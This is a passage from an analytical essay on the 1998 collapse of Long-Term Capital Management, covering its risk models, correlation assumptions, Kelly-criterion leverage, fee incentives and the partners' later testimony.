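| Ordinary months as steady as LTCM's before 1998, plus a rare disaster | about 12 years |
| The most extreme shape that is mathematically possible | about 6 years |

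Some retellings give a figure of eight years for the fat-tailed case. No standard curve with this standard deviation comes near that. Eight years is close to the limit in the last row, which follows from a theorem that holds for every distribution. At that limit, a fund makes the same small profit every month and then takes one catastrophic loss. LTCM's monthly results varied, so the limit does not fit, though the general pattern resembles LTCM's. One partner, quoted in the McGraw Hill note, compared the strategy to a giant vacuum cleaner sucking up nickels.

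The fourth row describes a fund whose ordinary months have a volatility of 11 percent a year, the same as LTCM's, and which also loses $1.71 billion about once every 12 years. Over a long period, the standard deviation of such a fund is about $206 million a month. LTCM's 14.5 percent could therefore have been a good estimate of the standard deviation. The error would then lie entirely in assuming that the odds of a disaster can be calculated from the standard deviation.

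The 12-year figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Rahl thinks events like those of 1998 happen about once a decade, and points to the much larger market movements of 2007 and 2008. Two crises are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they are enough to reject an interval of trillions of years.

### Correlations that were too low

The term "fat tail" describes the result but doesn't explain it. A fund can have a fat tail because normally unrelated trades lose money at the same time.

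LTCM needed the asset it owned and the asset it had sold short in each trade to move closely together. A teaching *Case Study* on the fund explains that the net risk looked small because the partners' models put this correlation very high. The fund also needed low correlation between trades, so that a loss on British swaps would not coincide with a loss on Royal Dutch shares. In August 1998 the paired prices diverged and the separate trades began to move together. The partner Richard Leahy told MacKenzie that the correlation between trades jumped to around 0.7.

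An invented fund with ten trades, each with a standard deviation of $10 million, shows how much this matters. If the trades were unconnected, the whole fund's standard deviation would be about $32 million, because gains on some trades would tend to offset losses on others. If they moved in perfect step, it would be $100 million. Now suppose each trade loses $30 million, or three standard deviations.

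| Correlation between trades | Standard deviation of the whole fund | The $300 million loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (LTCM's five years of data) | $44 million | 6.9 |
| 0.3 (LTCM's assumption) | $61 million | 4.9 |
| 0.7 (the crisis) | $85 million | 3.5 |

The individual losses were plausibly about three standard deviations each. Between June–July and September, the American swap spread rose by 0.23 points. The partners had estimated its standard deviation at 0.15 points a year, which is 0.075 points a quarter, so the rise was about three standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a move that large happens in roughly one quarter in 900. Waiting times on the scale of the age of the universe appear only when a model treats many such moves as independent.

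The assumption of low correlations doesn't fully explain the size of the loss. For the ten-trade fund, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the total risk by a factor of 1.4. The same increase in LTCM's risk would reduce the August loss from 8.3 standard deviations to 5.9, which on a bell curve is still a once in 46 million years event. The swings in the individual trades must also have grown a lot.

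### A market that knew the fund was in trouble

VaR treats price movements as independent of the fund. In 1998 LTCM's own troubles helped cause the price movements, and a better probability curve or a longer price history would have done less to fix this error than the others in its calculations.

The partners had expected spreads to widen now and then, which was partly why they made investors leave their money in for at least three years. According to Rosenfeld, they also assumed that when a gap between two prices grew, other traders would buy the bargain and stop it growing further. This was the orthodox view of their business. Jacobs, in *When Seemingly Infallible Arbitrage Strategies Fail*, contrasts it with portfolio insurance, which many people blamed for the stock-market crash of 1987. That strategy makes a fall worse because it sells shares as they drop. LTCM's kind of trading should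 in theory steady prices by pushing them back towards each other.

The theory works only if traders have money left and their bosses let them use it. By 1998 so many firms had copied LTCM that their overlapping positions formed what MacKenzie calls a superportfolio, and most of its owners were losing money at the same time. Costas Kaplanis of Salomon told him that a large, cautious British bank had made the same bet on swap spreads as Salomon and LTCM. Its managers saw the losses, disliked the swings in value and sold, which pushed the spread further against the others who held the bet.

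When LTCM had to trade, other traders could anticipate its orders. MacKenzie reports an analysis by Cai (2003) of trading in Treasury bond futures in Chicago, where LTCM was trying to buy back what it had sold short. Market makers on the exchange tended to buy a minute or two ahead of Bear Stearns, the fund's broker, so the fund paid more. Rumours also exaggerated LTCM's holdings. After the crisis, someone offered to buy six times as many Danish mortgage securities from the fund as it owned.

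The square root in the VaR formula is wrong when one day's loss makes the next day's loss more likely. If each loss should lead one to expect another half as large the next day, the same daily standard deviation of $45 million gives a monthly figure of about $345 million instead of $206 million. Feridun adds that the horizon was too short. A fund needs to know what it might lose in the time it would take to find new capital, which is hardest to find just after a large loss.

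Some critics blame VaR for the selling itself. They argue that as markets became more turbulent, measured VaR rose, firms hit their limits and sold, and their selling caused more turbulence. A trader whom MacKenzie interviewed complained of banks run by accountants who ordered people to close positions when they reached a limit. Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* argues that bank capital rules did not set off the selling. Rules that took effect around the start of 1998 tied commercial banks' capital to their VaR, but they used at least a year of past data and a 60-day average, so they moved too slowly to set off a panic. Most banks also held far more capital than the rules required. The daily trading results of six large American commercial banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000, much lower than one would expect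 if they all held the same positions.

This is a good answer about capital rules for commercial banks. It does less to rule out a role for the internal limits that firms set for their own trading desks, which can take effect within a day. An average over 27 months could also hide a few weeks in which everyone lost money at the same time. The sample also leaves out hedge funds and investment banks, which held much of the superportfolio.

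### Did the models use only five years of data?

Niall Ferguson's complaint that LTCM relied on five years of data is correct but incomplete. MacKenzie confirms that the fund estimated correlations from five years of observations, and Rahl says many of the models went back only three. Neither period includes the 1987 crash. Jorion also names short history as one of the two causes of the error in the fund's risk estimates.

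The choice of sample period could greatly change the estimate of risk. Rahl, citing Jorion, says that other samples from recent history would have given a standard deviation of $200 million a day instead of $45 million. August 21 would then have been a 2.75 standard deviation event, expected about once a year. But $200 million a day comes to $3.2 billion a year, about two thirds of the fund's capital. Partners who believed that estimate would have had to sell more than three quarters of their positions to get back to $45 million. The fund's volatility had been 11 percent a year over the previous four years, so they would have needed a strong reason to prefer a sample that implied much more risk to the recent one. The strongest reason was the losses in August.

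Some markets also lacked a longer record. Swaps date only from the early 1980s, so in 1998 no one had more than about 15 years of data on swap spreads, and the market was young and small for most of that time. The history of American shares goes back much further but is of limited help in predicting the gap between a swap rate and a bond yield.

The partners had thought about the 1987 crash, contrary to what Ferguson suggests. David Mullins had helped run the presidential task force that investigated it. Gérard Gennotte, who worked at the fund, had written an academic analysis of it, and Meriwether's group at Salomon had traded through it. LTCM opened in February 1994, the year a sharp rise in interest rates bankrupted Orange County, California.

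LTCM also ran stress tests, which estimate what a portfolio would lose in a particular disaster, but not how likely the disaster is. According to MacKenzie, it tested for a huge stock-market crash, a default by the Italian government, a devaluation by China and a failure of Europe's plans for a single currency. It set aside money in case lenders suddenly demanded bigger haircuts, bought what amounted to insurance against an Italian default, and arranged its positions to limit the harm from a collapse of the single currency. LTCM did a good deal of stress testing, so Feridun's verdict that it relied too much on VaR and too little on stress testing is too simple.

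The tests still had a gap. Every disaster on MacKenzie's list starts outside the fund's own trades, in a government or a stock market, but the Russian default did its damage through the other owners of LTCM's trades. A test for that would have asked what would happen if everyone who held the fund's positions had to get out in the same month. Data from 1987 or a look at how many firms had copied the fund might have prompted the question. Salomon's closure of its American bond-arbitrage desk in July was an early, small-scale example of such an exit.

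### What a wrong figure says about the people who used it

Jorion's reconstruction shows that LTCM's risk figures were a very poor guide to extreme losses. This supports the charge that the partners underestimated tail risk, at least in their calculations. It is harder to tell from the figures alone whether the partners believed them, and why.

The partners had grounds for thinking their risk estimates cautious. By the end of 1997 the fund had 47 monthly results. If returns follow a bell curve, that is enough to estimate the true standard deviation to within about 10 percent, so a realised volatility of 11 percent would make the estimate of 14.5 percent look clearly too high. But if disasters come once in 12 years, the inference is nearly worthless, because the fund would probably have seen none in its first four years.

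LTCM also had far more capital than the rules for banks would have required. For market risk, a bank had to hold at least three times its ten-day VaR at 99 percent confidence. LTCM's ten-day VaR was $105 million times the square root of ten, or $332 million, so the same rule would have required about $1 billion. The fund had $4.7 billion, more than four times that amount, though this comparison depended on its estimate of $45 million in daily volatility.

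The partners did not take the raw figures at face value, since they raised a measured correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. In the crisis it reached 0.7. This looks like overprecision, meaning that they knew they needed a margin for error but made it too small. Another possible explanation is that they regarded the model as a guide to ordinary months only and relied on the stress tests and the three-year lock on investors' money for extraordinary ones. Harvard Magazine recalls that Robert Merton warned his Harvard students on the day he won the Nobel prize that measuring a risk does not get rid of it, but a partner who believed that could still have approved all of these figures.

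## What betting theory says about the fund's leverage

A fund can lose nearly everything because its managers misjudged the odds, or because they judged the odds correctly, took a good bet and were unlucky. Stulz (2008), in *Risk Management Failures*, used LTCM to show how hard it is to tell these cases apart afterwards.

### What a huge loss proves

Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, imagined that in January 1998 the partners could choose trades with a 99 percent chance of earning 25 percent over the year, before fees, and a 1 percent chance of losing 70 percent. The average return would be 0.99 × 25 − 0.01 × 70, or 24.05 percent, which is excellent. He thought such odds plausible because the fund had told investors to expect a loss above 20 percent in only one year out of fifty. If the partners knew the odds exactly, nobody could have measured the risk better, even if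 the fund then lost 70 percent. Whether they should have refused the bet is a separate question of how much risk to accept.

If the chance of the big loss was really 25 percent, the average return was only 1.25 percent, less than Treasury bills paid at the time, and the trades were a blunder. The fund could lose 70 percent once under either set of odds, so Stulz concluded that the loss alone was not enough to tell which odds were correct.

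He goes a little too far. A loss like that is 25 times as likely under the second, worse set of odds as under the first, but four good years beforehand are about three times as likely under the first. Together, the loss and the good years favour the second set by roughly 8 to 1. That would change the mind of someone who had thought the two sets equally likely in 1994, but someone who had started out 99 percent sure of the first should still be 92 percent sure of it. The verdict therefore depends mostly on the partners' reasons for their estimate.

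Stulz would look for these reasons in what the partners knew when they decided and how they used it. Three of his six types of risk management failure fit LTCM best: mismeasuring a known risk, leaving a risk out, and choosing a poor measure. The fund's record doesn't show which of these applies, since it had only eight losing months up to the end of 1997, the worst a loss of 2.9 percent. The jump in correlations doesn't settle the matter either, because correlations may vary unpredictably, and Stulz would call it a mistake only if the partners had not allowed for such jumps. The case against them is stronger on the risk they left out, because they knew others had copied their trades but did not account for the copiers all selling at once.

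Jorion had found the fund's risk estimates badly wrong. He later quoted Stulz's point approvingly when writing about the banks that lost heavily in the credit crisis.

### Why a bet with a good average can ruin the bettor

Stulz gives a third set of odds: a 90 percent chance of gaining 25 percent, a 1 percent chance of losing 70 percent and a 9 percent chance of losing everything. The average return is 12.8 percent, but a fund that took this bet every year would have less than a 10 percent chance of lasting 25 years. An investor who keeps reinvesting the same money therefore needs a measure other than the average return.

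John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, published a rule for how much to bet in 1956. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a bettor can back heads at even odds, staking 40 percent of her money on every toss gains her 8 percent a toss on average. But each win multiplies her money by 1.4 and each loss multiplies it by 0.6, so six wins and four losses leave her with slightly less than she started with. With a stake of 20 percent, the same ten tosses leave her 22 percent richer, and with 10 percent they leave her 16 percent richer. No other fixed share does better than 20 percent.

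*Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1975) defines the Kelly rule as choosing the stake that maximises the average of the logarithm of one's wealth. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so over many bets the total settles close to the average. Daniel Bernoulli had proposed logarithms around 1730 as a measure of what money is worth to people, but Kelly wrote, in a passage that Entropic Thoughts quotes, that his choice had "nothing to do with the value function" a gambler attaches to money.

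People who know the odds can still bet the wrong amount. The Economist's *How to avoid a common investment mistake* (2023) describes an experiment in which 61 finance and economics students and young financiers bet on a coin whose odds they knew. Each got $25 and enough time for about 300 tosses, and could keep any winnings up to $250. Betting 10 percent of their pot on every toss would have reached the cap 94 percent of the time. The average payout was $91, and 28 percent of the players lost everything. Nearly a third staked their whole pot on a single toss. Since the players knew the odds, their mistake was in sizing their bets rather than in judging the risk.

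### The formula for borrowed money

For a fund that borrows to buy assets, the yearly growth rate of its capital is approximately

g(f) = r + f(m − r) − f²s²/2

Here f is leverage, m is the yearly return on the assets, r is the interest rate and s is the volatility of the assets. The middle term is the profit left after interest, and it grows in proportion to leverage. The last term is the cost of fluctuation. An investor who gains 10 percent and then loses 10 percent has 99 percent of the original money, so the swings cost 1 percent over two periods, or half of 10 percent squared in each. Leverage of 2 doubles the swings and quadruples this cost. Growth is fastest at

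f* = (m − r)/s²

At twice the leverage that maximizes long-run growth, fluctuations cancel the assets' extra return, and the capital grows no faster than cash. At higher leverage it does worse than cash, even though the assets are still profitable on average.

Suppose the assets earn 1 percent a year more than the interest on the loans. If their volatility is 2 percent, the best leverage is 0.01/0.0004, or 25, and borrowing adds 12.5 percentage points a year to growth. If the volatility is really 4 percent, the best leverage is only 6.25. A fund that stays at 25 then loses about 25 percent of its capital a year in log terms, or 22 percent in ordinary terms, before counting interest on its own money.

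| Leverage | Added growth if volatility is 2% | If it is 3% | If it is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 12.5 | 9.4% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 25 | 12.5% | −3.1% | −25% |
| 50 | 0% | −62.5% | −150% |

Volatility reduces growth in proportion to the square of leverage. At leverage of 25, halving the profit margin to 0.5 percent would cut the added growth to zero, and doubling the volatility would make it steeply negative. At low leverage, the same mistake about volatility would lower growth by a couple of percentage points a year.

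Many practitioners therefore bet half the Kelly stake. In the example, leverage of 12.5 keeps three quarters of the added growth, and a fund whose volatility is twice its estimate breaks even. Theory also supports betting less. In 1969 Robert Merton, later an LTCM partner, derived a formula that divides (m − r)/s² by a measure of the investor's dislike of risk. As Bernstein (2023) explains, a value of 1 gives the Kelly stake and a value of 2 gives half of it.

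Investors still use the rule to judge hedge funds. For example, *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) applies it to a fund that had to sell its holdings in July 2026.

### Whether LTCM bet too much

Lleo and Ziemba (2014), in *How to Lose Money in Derivatives*, write that LTCM bet more than the Kelly stake, and they blame overbetting for nearly every such disaster. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who beat casinos at blackjack and then ran a very steady investment fund, agreed. In a talk reported in Compounding My Interests' *How did Ed Thorp Win in Blackjack and the Stock Market?*, he called LTCM's strategy the anti-Kelly and said its people "thought Kelly made no sense".

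The partners' own figures don't support this. The fund earned about 25 percent before fees in 1997, roughly 20 percentage points more than cash, and its modeled volatility was 14.5 percent. The Kelly formula then gives 0.20/0.145², or 9.5, so LTCM was betting about a tenth of the Kelly stake and could have raised its leverage from 28 to more than 250. With the more turbulent sample that Jorion mentions, volatility is about 68 percent of capital a year. The formula then gives about 0.43, which means the fund was betting more than twice the Kelly stake. A partner who followed the Kelly rule using the model's volatility would have raised the fund's leverage and gone bust sooner.

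The formula also assumes that prices move in small steps, so a fund can cut its positions as it loses money. A sudden loss needs a separate calculation. LTCM's loss of $4.6 billion was about 3.6 percent of the assets it held at the start of 1998. Suppose, as a rough model, that the assets beat the interest rate by 0.7 percentage points in ordinary years (about 20 percent on capital at LTCM's leverage) and lose 3.6 percent in a disaster year.

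| Chance of a disaster year | Leverage with the fastest growth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26 |
| 1 in 50 | 24 |
| 1 in 12 | 14 |
| 1 in 6 or more | none, because the trades are not worth making |

LTCM's leverage of 28 is too high in every row of the table, because at that level one disaster wipes out the fund. It is only slightly too high if disasters come once a century, but about double the best figure if they come once in 12 years. Bernstein calls the events of August 1998 "at most a five-year rain shower". If events that frequent could always do this much damage, the partners should not have made the trades at any leverage. That is a much harsher criticism than saying they borrowed too much, and the years before 1998 give it little support.

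A four-year record is too short to show the true chance of a disaster, so the consequences of guessing wrong matter more than the best guess. In this model, leverage of 14 when disasters come once a century lowers growth by about 5 points a year. Leverage of 26 when they come once in 12 years lowers it by about 10 points and makes it negative. An investor unsure how often disasters come should therefore lean towards the lower leverage. The partners instead raised leverage at the end of 1997 by paying out capital while keeping their positions.

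### How a sound trade ends in a forced sale

For a convergence trader, the size of the disaster depends on how much he borrows, although the analysis so far has assumed otherwise. Shleifer and Vishny explained this link in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), before LTCM collapsed. They start with two futures contracts on the same German government bonds, one costing 240,000 marks in London and the other 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the prices meet, he makes 5,000 marks.

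If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange demands 5,000 marks from him at once. The trade is now better, because the gap he expects to close has doubled. He is still certain to profit if he has enough cash to keep the position open, but otherwise he has to close it at a loss.

Their model adds investors who supply the money but cannot follow the trades and see only the results. After a loss, they reasonably suspect that the trader is less able than they thought, and some take their money out. In the paper's numerical example, an asset is worth 1 and costs 0.90 because other people are too pessimistic about it. Specialist traders have put all their funds, 0.20, into it. Each 10 percent they lose cuts their funds by 12 percent. When pessimism deepens, their funds fall to 0.164 and they have to sell some of their holdings at 0.76. Anyone who could buy at that price and wait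 would make 31 percent. If the traders had been able to restore their funds to 0.20, the price would have fallen only to 0.80.

Shleifer and Vishny calculate that investing everything is the best choice for the traders in this example as long as the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35 percent. A rational trader can therefore knowingly accept a one-in-three risk of a forced sale. This supports Stulz's argument, because a forced sale does not by itself show that anyone misjudged anything.

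LTCM limited withdrawals by making its investors stay for at least three years, but it was still exposed to its creditors. Shleifer and Vishny had warned that creditors usually want their money as soon as the collateral falls close to the value of the debt, and that they can often get out before the investors do. According to Brookings, the partners kept saying in September 1998 that their strategies would work if they had more time, while lenders asked for more collateral and a $500 million bank loan came due on the 23rd. Lleo and Ziemba write that the fund sold its most liquid positions first, although Merton and Scholes had recommended selling evenly across the portfolio. Selling those first raised cash quickly but left the fund with the positions that were hardest to sell.

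Shleifer and Vishny had been circulating the paper since July 1995, and a leading finance journal published it in March 1997. A firm with so many finance professors would probably have known of it, so the partners can't easily claim that nobody had thought of the danger. But they could not have learned from the paper how big the danger was, because each trader in its model is too small to move the price, and LTCM was large enough for its own distress to move several markets. LTCM's chance of disaster rose with its borrowing, so its best leverage was lower than any calculation with fixed odds would give.

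### How much of his own money Haghani risked

Victor Haghani, who helped found LTCM and ran its London office, came to think he had got the size of his bet wrong. He and a colleague wrote a book about it, *The Missing Billionaires* (Haghani and White, 2023), which centers on Kelly's and Merton's formulas. Haghani had put 80 percent of his family's wealth into the fund, and in the book he describes his loss as "a nine-figure hit".

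In *What LTCM co-founder Victor Haghani learned from its collapse* (Powell, 2023), Haghani said he had always thought there was a small chance of something very bad, but had not weighed it properly when investing for his family. He would still invest a lot in the fund if he could choose again, "just not as much". He also admitted that, although he worked at the forefront of finance, he gave no real thought to personal investing until he was almost 40. At Salomon he had kept his savings mostly in company stock and cash, and at LTCM the fund seemed the only place to put his money.

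Merton's approach gives a rough estimate of how much to invest. Suppose the fund beats cash by 20 percent in an ordinary year and loses 90 percent in a disaster, and the investor's risk aversion is 2, at the low end of what Haghani and White think typical. The best share of wealth to invest is then about 83 percent if disasters come once a century and 35 percent if they come once in 12 years. Haghani's 80 percent was about right for someone who expected a disaster once a century. His regret suggests that he now thinks a disaster was more likely, or that he should have counted his job and future earnings as part of the same bet.

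Bernstein admires the book but complains that Haghani says little about whether the firm's own bets were too big. In the interview, Haghani did say he wished the partners had kept the capital they paid out in 1997. The reasoning behind his regret is much like Buffett's complaint about people risking money they need to gain money they don't, because a second billion improves a person's life far less than losing the first would harm it.

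### Fees and the partners' own stake

A less flattering explanation is that the partners knew the bet was too big and made it anyway because other people would bear much of the loss. They took a quarter of the profits as a fee and did not have to refund anything after a bad year. Lleo and Ziemba compare this kind of fee to a free option on the investors' money. Ziemba and Roy Kouwenberg found that hedge funds with such fees had larger downside risk and lower average returns than funds without them.

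But the same research found that the temptation is much weaker when managers own at least 30 percent of the fund, and LTCM's partners owned a third. Risk Takers' *Long-Term Capital Mismanagement* puts their stake at $1.9 billion at its height.

A rough calculation shows how the partners' own stake affected their incentives. In early 1998 they had $1.6 billion in the fund, alongside $3.1 billion of other people's money. A 25 percent gain would bring them $400 million on their own money and about $190 million in performance fees, while a 90 percent loss would cost them $1.44 billion. On their own money alone, the gamble is profitable on average if the chance of the loss is below 22 percent. The fee raises that limit to 29 percent, which made the partners somewhat more willing to gamble, but a manager with nothing in the fund would take the bet at almost any odds.

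One reply is that much of the partners' stake came from fees, and people may risk winnings more freely than savings. The $146 million the partners invested in 1994 would have grown to about $600 million by the end of 1997 at the fund's returns before fees, and most of the rest of the stake was probably fees they had left in the fund. But according to Lleo and Ziemba, the partners also put in another $100 million from personal bank loans after the payout, and the debt drove some of them into bankruptcy.

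Stulz asked what would lead managers to make good decisions if stakes that large did not. A stake gives managers a reason to be careful, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate they believe. Senior executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers owned hundreds of millions of dollars of their firms' shares at the peak, and both firms collapsed in 2008.

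## What the partners, their critics and their competitors said

The partners' stake shows that they believed in the fund, but not how confident they were or about what. Their remarks at the time are better evidence of that. However, most of those remarks were published only after the collapse, when the witnesses knew the outcome and many had reputations to repair.

### What the partners told investors

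LTCM gave its investors numerical estimates of risk, including a loss of 20 percent or more in one year out of fifty. The partners also described the danger in words, according to *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998), which reconstructed their first fundraising tour for The Wall Street Journal. When investors asked what could go wrong, the partners said that a sudden rush into very safe securities, such as Treasury bonds, could wreck their bets on riskier ones. That is a fair description of what happened in August 1998. The partners foresaw the right disaster but underestimated it, so they can fairly be accused of overprecision.

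In October 1997 Merton warned his Harvard students against the same error, telling them that nobody gets rid of a risk by measuring it. Harvard Magazine takes this warning from Lowenstein's book, which came out three years later. Scholes gave his warning publicly that winter in his Nobel address, where he predicted that "there will be failures" among firms making the kinds of transactions his fund favored. Neither man had to give up anything to make his remark. At the end of 1997 the partners returned $2.7 billion of capital and kept their positions. Someone can sincerely expect failures in his industry but none at his own firm, which would be overplacement.

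Scholes came closest to showing overplacement at an early sales meeting with Conseco Capital Management, the investment arm of an insurance company. Andrew Chow, who ran derivatives there, told him that the market couldn't contain many true pricing anomalies. According to Conseco's president, Scholes answered, "As long as there continue to be people like you, we'll make money." Conseco showed the visitors out. In the parking lot, Scholes told a salesman that the meetings had exhausted him and he was sorry he had lost his temper.

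The remark was rude, but it held up for three years. The fund returned more than 40 percent after fees in both 1995 and 1996, when the average hedge fund returned 16 and 17 percent. Until 1997 most of the visible evidence supported Scholes, which weakens the charge of overplacement. Traders in this business also have no reason to trade unless they believe they see something the other side has missed.

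Mullins, the former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board, made a less defensible claim to Terry Sullivan, who ran an investment advisory firm in Ohio and visited the fund in February 1994. According to Sullivan's notes, Mullins said he was in the "heads" of Federal Reserve members and could "figure out" what they would do. Sullivan took the notes before the collapse, so hindsight can't have influenced them. This makes them some of the better evidence for overplacement, though what Mullins said in a sales pitch is a poor guide to what he privately believed.

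The same caution applies to the best example of overestimation. In September 1998 Marlon Pease, finance director at the University of Pittsburgh, flew to Connecticut to ask about the $5 million his university had in the fund. He recalls Merton and Scholes telling him that they were looking to raise about $1 billion by the end of the month and another billion after that. By September 18 the partners were telling the New York Fed that they could not raise new money. This was one of their few forecasts about their own performance that included a sum and a deadline, and it was badly wrong. But they were asking Pease for money, so they had reason to sound confident whether they were or not. Pease thought they should have been more candid.

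Meriwether's remarks that summer fit overprecision better. After the fund lost about 10 percent in June 1998, its worst month up to then, he told an executive at the Swiss bank UBS that he had never expected the high returns to continue without a break. He added that the fund was adding to its main bond trades while cutting back in emerging markets. So he had allowed for a bad month, but not for how far prices could still move against him.

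### Who had doubts before August 1998

Several people doubted the fund, or later said they had. The table lists each doubt and the kind of overconfidence it implies.

| Who | Doubt | Error implied |
|---|---|---|
| Seth Klarman, investor | It was reckless to borrow so much and not allow for rare events | Overprecision |
| Paul Samuelson, economist and Merton's mentor | Extraordinary events could upset the markets | Overprecision |
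| Eugene Fama, economist and Scholes's teacher | Prices jump, so real markets are riskier than models, and more so once the fund added shares | Overprecision |
| Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger, asked to invest in 1993 | The fund planned to borrow too much | None necessarily, since a bet can be too big at known odds |
| Credit staff at UBS, 1994 | The fund had a short record and heavy debts elsewhere | None necessarily |
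| Scholes, at partners' risk meetings | The fund had no "informational advantage" over other traders in simple currency bets | Overplacement |
| Scholes, at the same meetings | "What if you had to get out?" | Overestimation of control |
| Scholes, Merton and Mullins | The fund might be setting aside too little collateral for exotic trades such as Danish mortgage bonds | Overprecision |

Fama's doubt goes back furthest. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, describes him as the best-known supporter in the 1960s of the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's model of prices, in which long calm spells can end suddenly in huge changes. Scholes studied under Fama at Chicago, so he almost certainly knew the argument about fat tails. Most of the other doubts became public only after the fund failed. In *Arbitrage*, his chapter on LTCM, MacKenzie says it is hard to find anyone, inside the fund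 or outside it, who provably called it wildly risky before the crisis. UBS's credit staff may come closest to an exception, because their recommendation to refuse credit was formal and dated. Their executives pressed them until they approved the financing.

Buffett objected to LTCM's borrowing, not its trades. Hsu (2007), in the blog post *Fisher on credit meltdown*, relays finance professor Jeremy Siegel's account of Buffett answering a student's question about LTCM. Buffett said that during the crisis, older Treasury bonds yielded 0.3 percentage points more than the newest ones, though they matured only six months apart, and he thought this made no economic sense. He plainly wished he had been able to buy the positions. He had been on holiday in Alaska with Bill Gates when the deal came up, and joked that Gates had cost him about $3 billion. Unlike LTCM, his company had the cash to wait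 for the gap to close.

The doubts within the partnership matter most for the popular lesson because they came from the two Nobel laureates and the former central banker. If academic distinction had made the partners overconfident, one would expect these three to have been the least worried. There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Siconolfi and colleagues published the story eight weeks after the rescue, when everyone at the fund had an interest in claiming to have objected. A fund spokesman denied that Scholes had opposed the trades in question or that there had been serious divisions over strategy.

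Even if we accept the account of Scholes's objections, he was worried mainly about the wrong trades. He disliked a bet on the Norwegian krone against the German mark because it lacked a "date with destiny", a day on which the two prices had to meet, and he was far more comfortable with trades based on intricate models. By Lowenstein's breakdown, bets on the direction of developed markets cost the fund $371 million, or about 8 percent of its losses. Almost two thirds of the losses came from swaps and stock-market volatility, which were well suited to the models. Scholes was right to ask about having to get out of trades, and the partners seem to have had no good answer.

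Sullivan pulled his clients' $10 million out after a trader told him that the fund was betting on the merger of two office-supply chains, which was not the strategy he had signed up for. Unlike most witnesses, he refused credit for foresight, telling the reporters that he had "dodged a bazooka" through "dumb luck".

### How the partners explained it afterwards

Meriwether's explanation changed a good deal in two years. On September 2, 1998, he wrote to investors that the size of the losses had shocked the partners too, and according to The Wall Street Journal he at first blamed the market. A year later, Dunbar described him as "unrepentant" in *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge*. In August 2000 he told the Journal that "Our whole approach was fundamentally flawed" and that he felt enormous remorse, as quoted in Investment Executive's *Meriwether admits mistakes in Long Term Capital debacle*.

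In another interview at about the same time, Meriwether sounded much less sorry about the approach. In the Irish Times' *Meriwether a man for all seasons*, he treated the crisis as proof that his kind of trading works, because panic had created the bargains he looked for. By his account, his mistake was failing to see how many other investors had copied his trades, and he lacked the capital to wait. He had thought that well-informed investors without debts, such as pension funds, would step in early to buy what others were dumping. "I am not so sure we would have said this earlier", he added, before granting that markets can be more chaotic than anyone would predict. That is about as direct an admission of overprecision as any partner has made.

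Eric Rosenfeld said in the same interview that the flawed idea was "the concept that diversification mattered". The idea had worked in normal times but left the fund with far more risk than expected in the crisis. He also said that investors ran from the particular kind of trade that LTCM and its competitors all held, disputing the usual account of a flight to quality, in which they ran from risky assets to safe ones.

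Scholes blamed the way the markets worked. The Economist's *When the sea dries up* (1999) reports a speech he gave on the first anniversary of the rescue, in which he called the episode a "non-fault bankruptcy". Big banks used similar systems for managing risk, so they tended to withdraw their money from a market at the same moment, leaving nobody to buy. He wanted firms to be able to buy options to sell their assets at an agreed price in a crisis. Failing that, he thought they should sell gradually as their assets fell in value, instead of relying on a fixed reserve that comes into play too late. He developed the theory in an academic paper, *Crisis and Risk Management* (2000), which argues that the extra return on assets that are hard to sell varies a great deal over time and depends on how institutions react to financial crises.

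This is sensible economics, but it leaves out the partners. He came closest to including them when he remarked that stress tests depend on the creative abilities of the people who run them. LTCM had run such tests, but none is known to have covered a rush by the fund's own imitators to close their positions. He later told MacKenzie that perhaps the fund's error was failing to realize how global the world was becoming.

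Haghani has been the most specific, but more about the share of his family's money that he put into the fund than about the firm's own bets. In MacKenzie's chapter, Merton mainly describes the events of September 1998, including how the letter to investors leaked and how banks chose prices that let them demand more collateral. He does not say there what he had believed about the odds.

### Why testimony after the event needs discounting

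Hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having foreseen what in fact happened, can distort accounts like these. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. A banker who had a passing worry about LTCM in 1996 may honestly remember that worry as a conviction.

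William Sharpe, a Nobel laureate and a colleague of Scholes's at Stanford, made a comment in November 1998 that passes this test. He said finance professors teach that nobody can earn 40 percent a year without some risk of losing a lot of money. Anyone could have worked that out from the fund's published returns in 1996, without knowing anything about Russia.

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what people could know when they made it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed it in 1988 with descriptions of medical decisions that differed only in the result. People rated the decision as better when the patient did well. Portraits of Meriwether show the same bias. A month after the collapse, Euromoney's *John Meriwether, founding partner, Long-Term Capital Management* described his career at Salomon and attributed to him an "almost obsessive hunger for ever bigger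 positions". Lowenstein, who was no admirer of the fund, described the same career two years later and thought him "cautious to a fault".

The third distortion is self-justification, which can take the form of a confession. In August 2000 Meriwether was running a new fund, for which he had hoped to raise $1 billion and had about $375 million. Potential investors needed to hear both that he had learned something and that the method worked. Admitting that he had overlooked the firms copying his trades and held too little capital satisfied both needs, because he could correct these mistakes without giving up the strategy. The admission may still be true, but the partners' testimony needs support from market prices or from people who gained nothing by it.

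### How MacKenzie tested the partners' account

MacKenzie's book draws on more than 60 interviews with finance theorists and market participants, including Meriwether, Rosenfeld, Merton, Scholes and Richard Leahy of LTCM. To check whether the five were excusing themselves, he then interviewed people who had traded in the same markets at the same time. These included Costas Kaplanis of Salomon, whose firm had lost money on the same trades, and hedge-fund and bank traders with no connection to LTCM. He also compared the interviewees' accounts with price movements in 1998.

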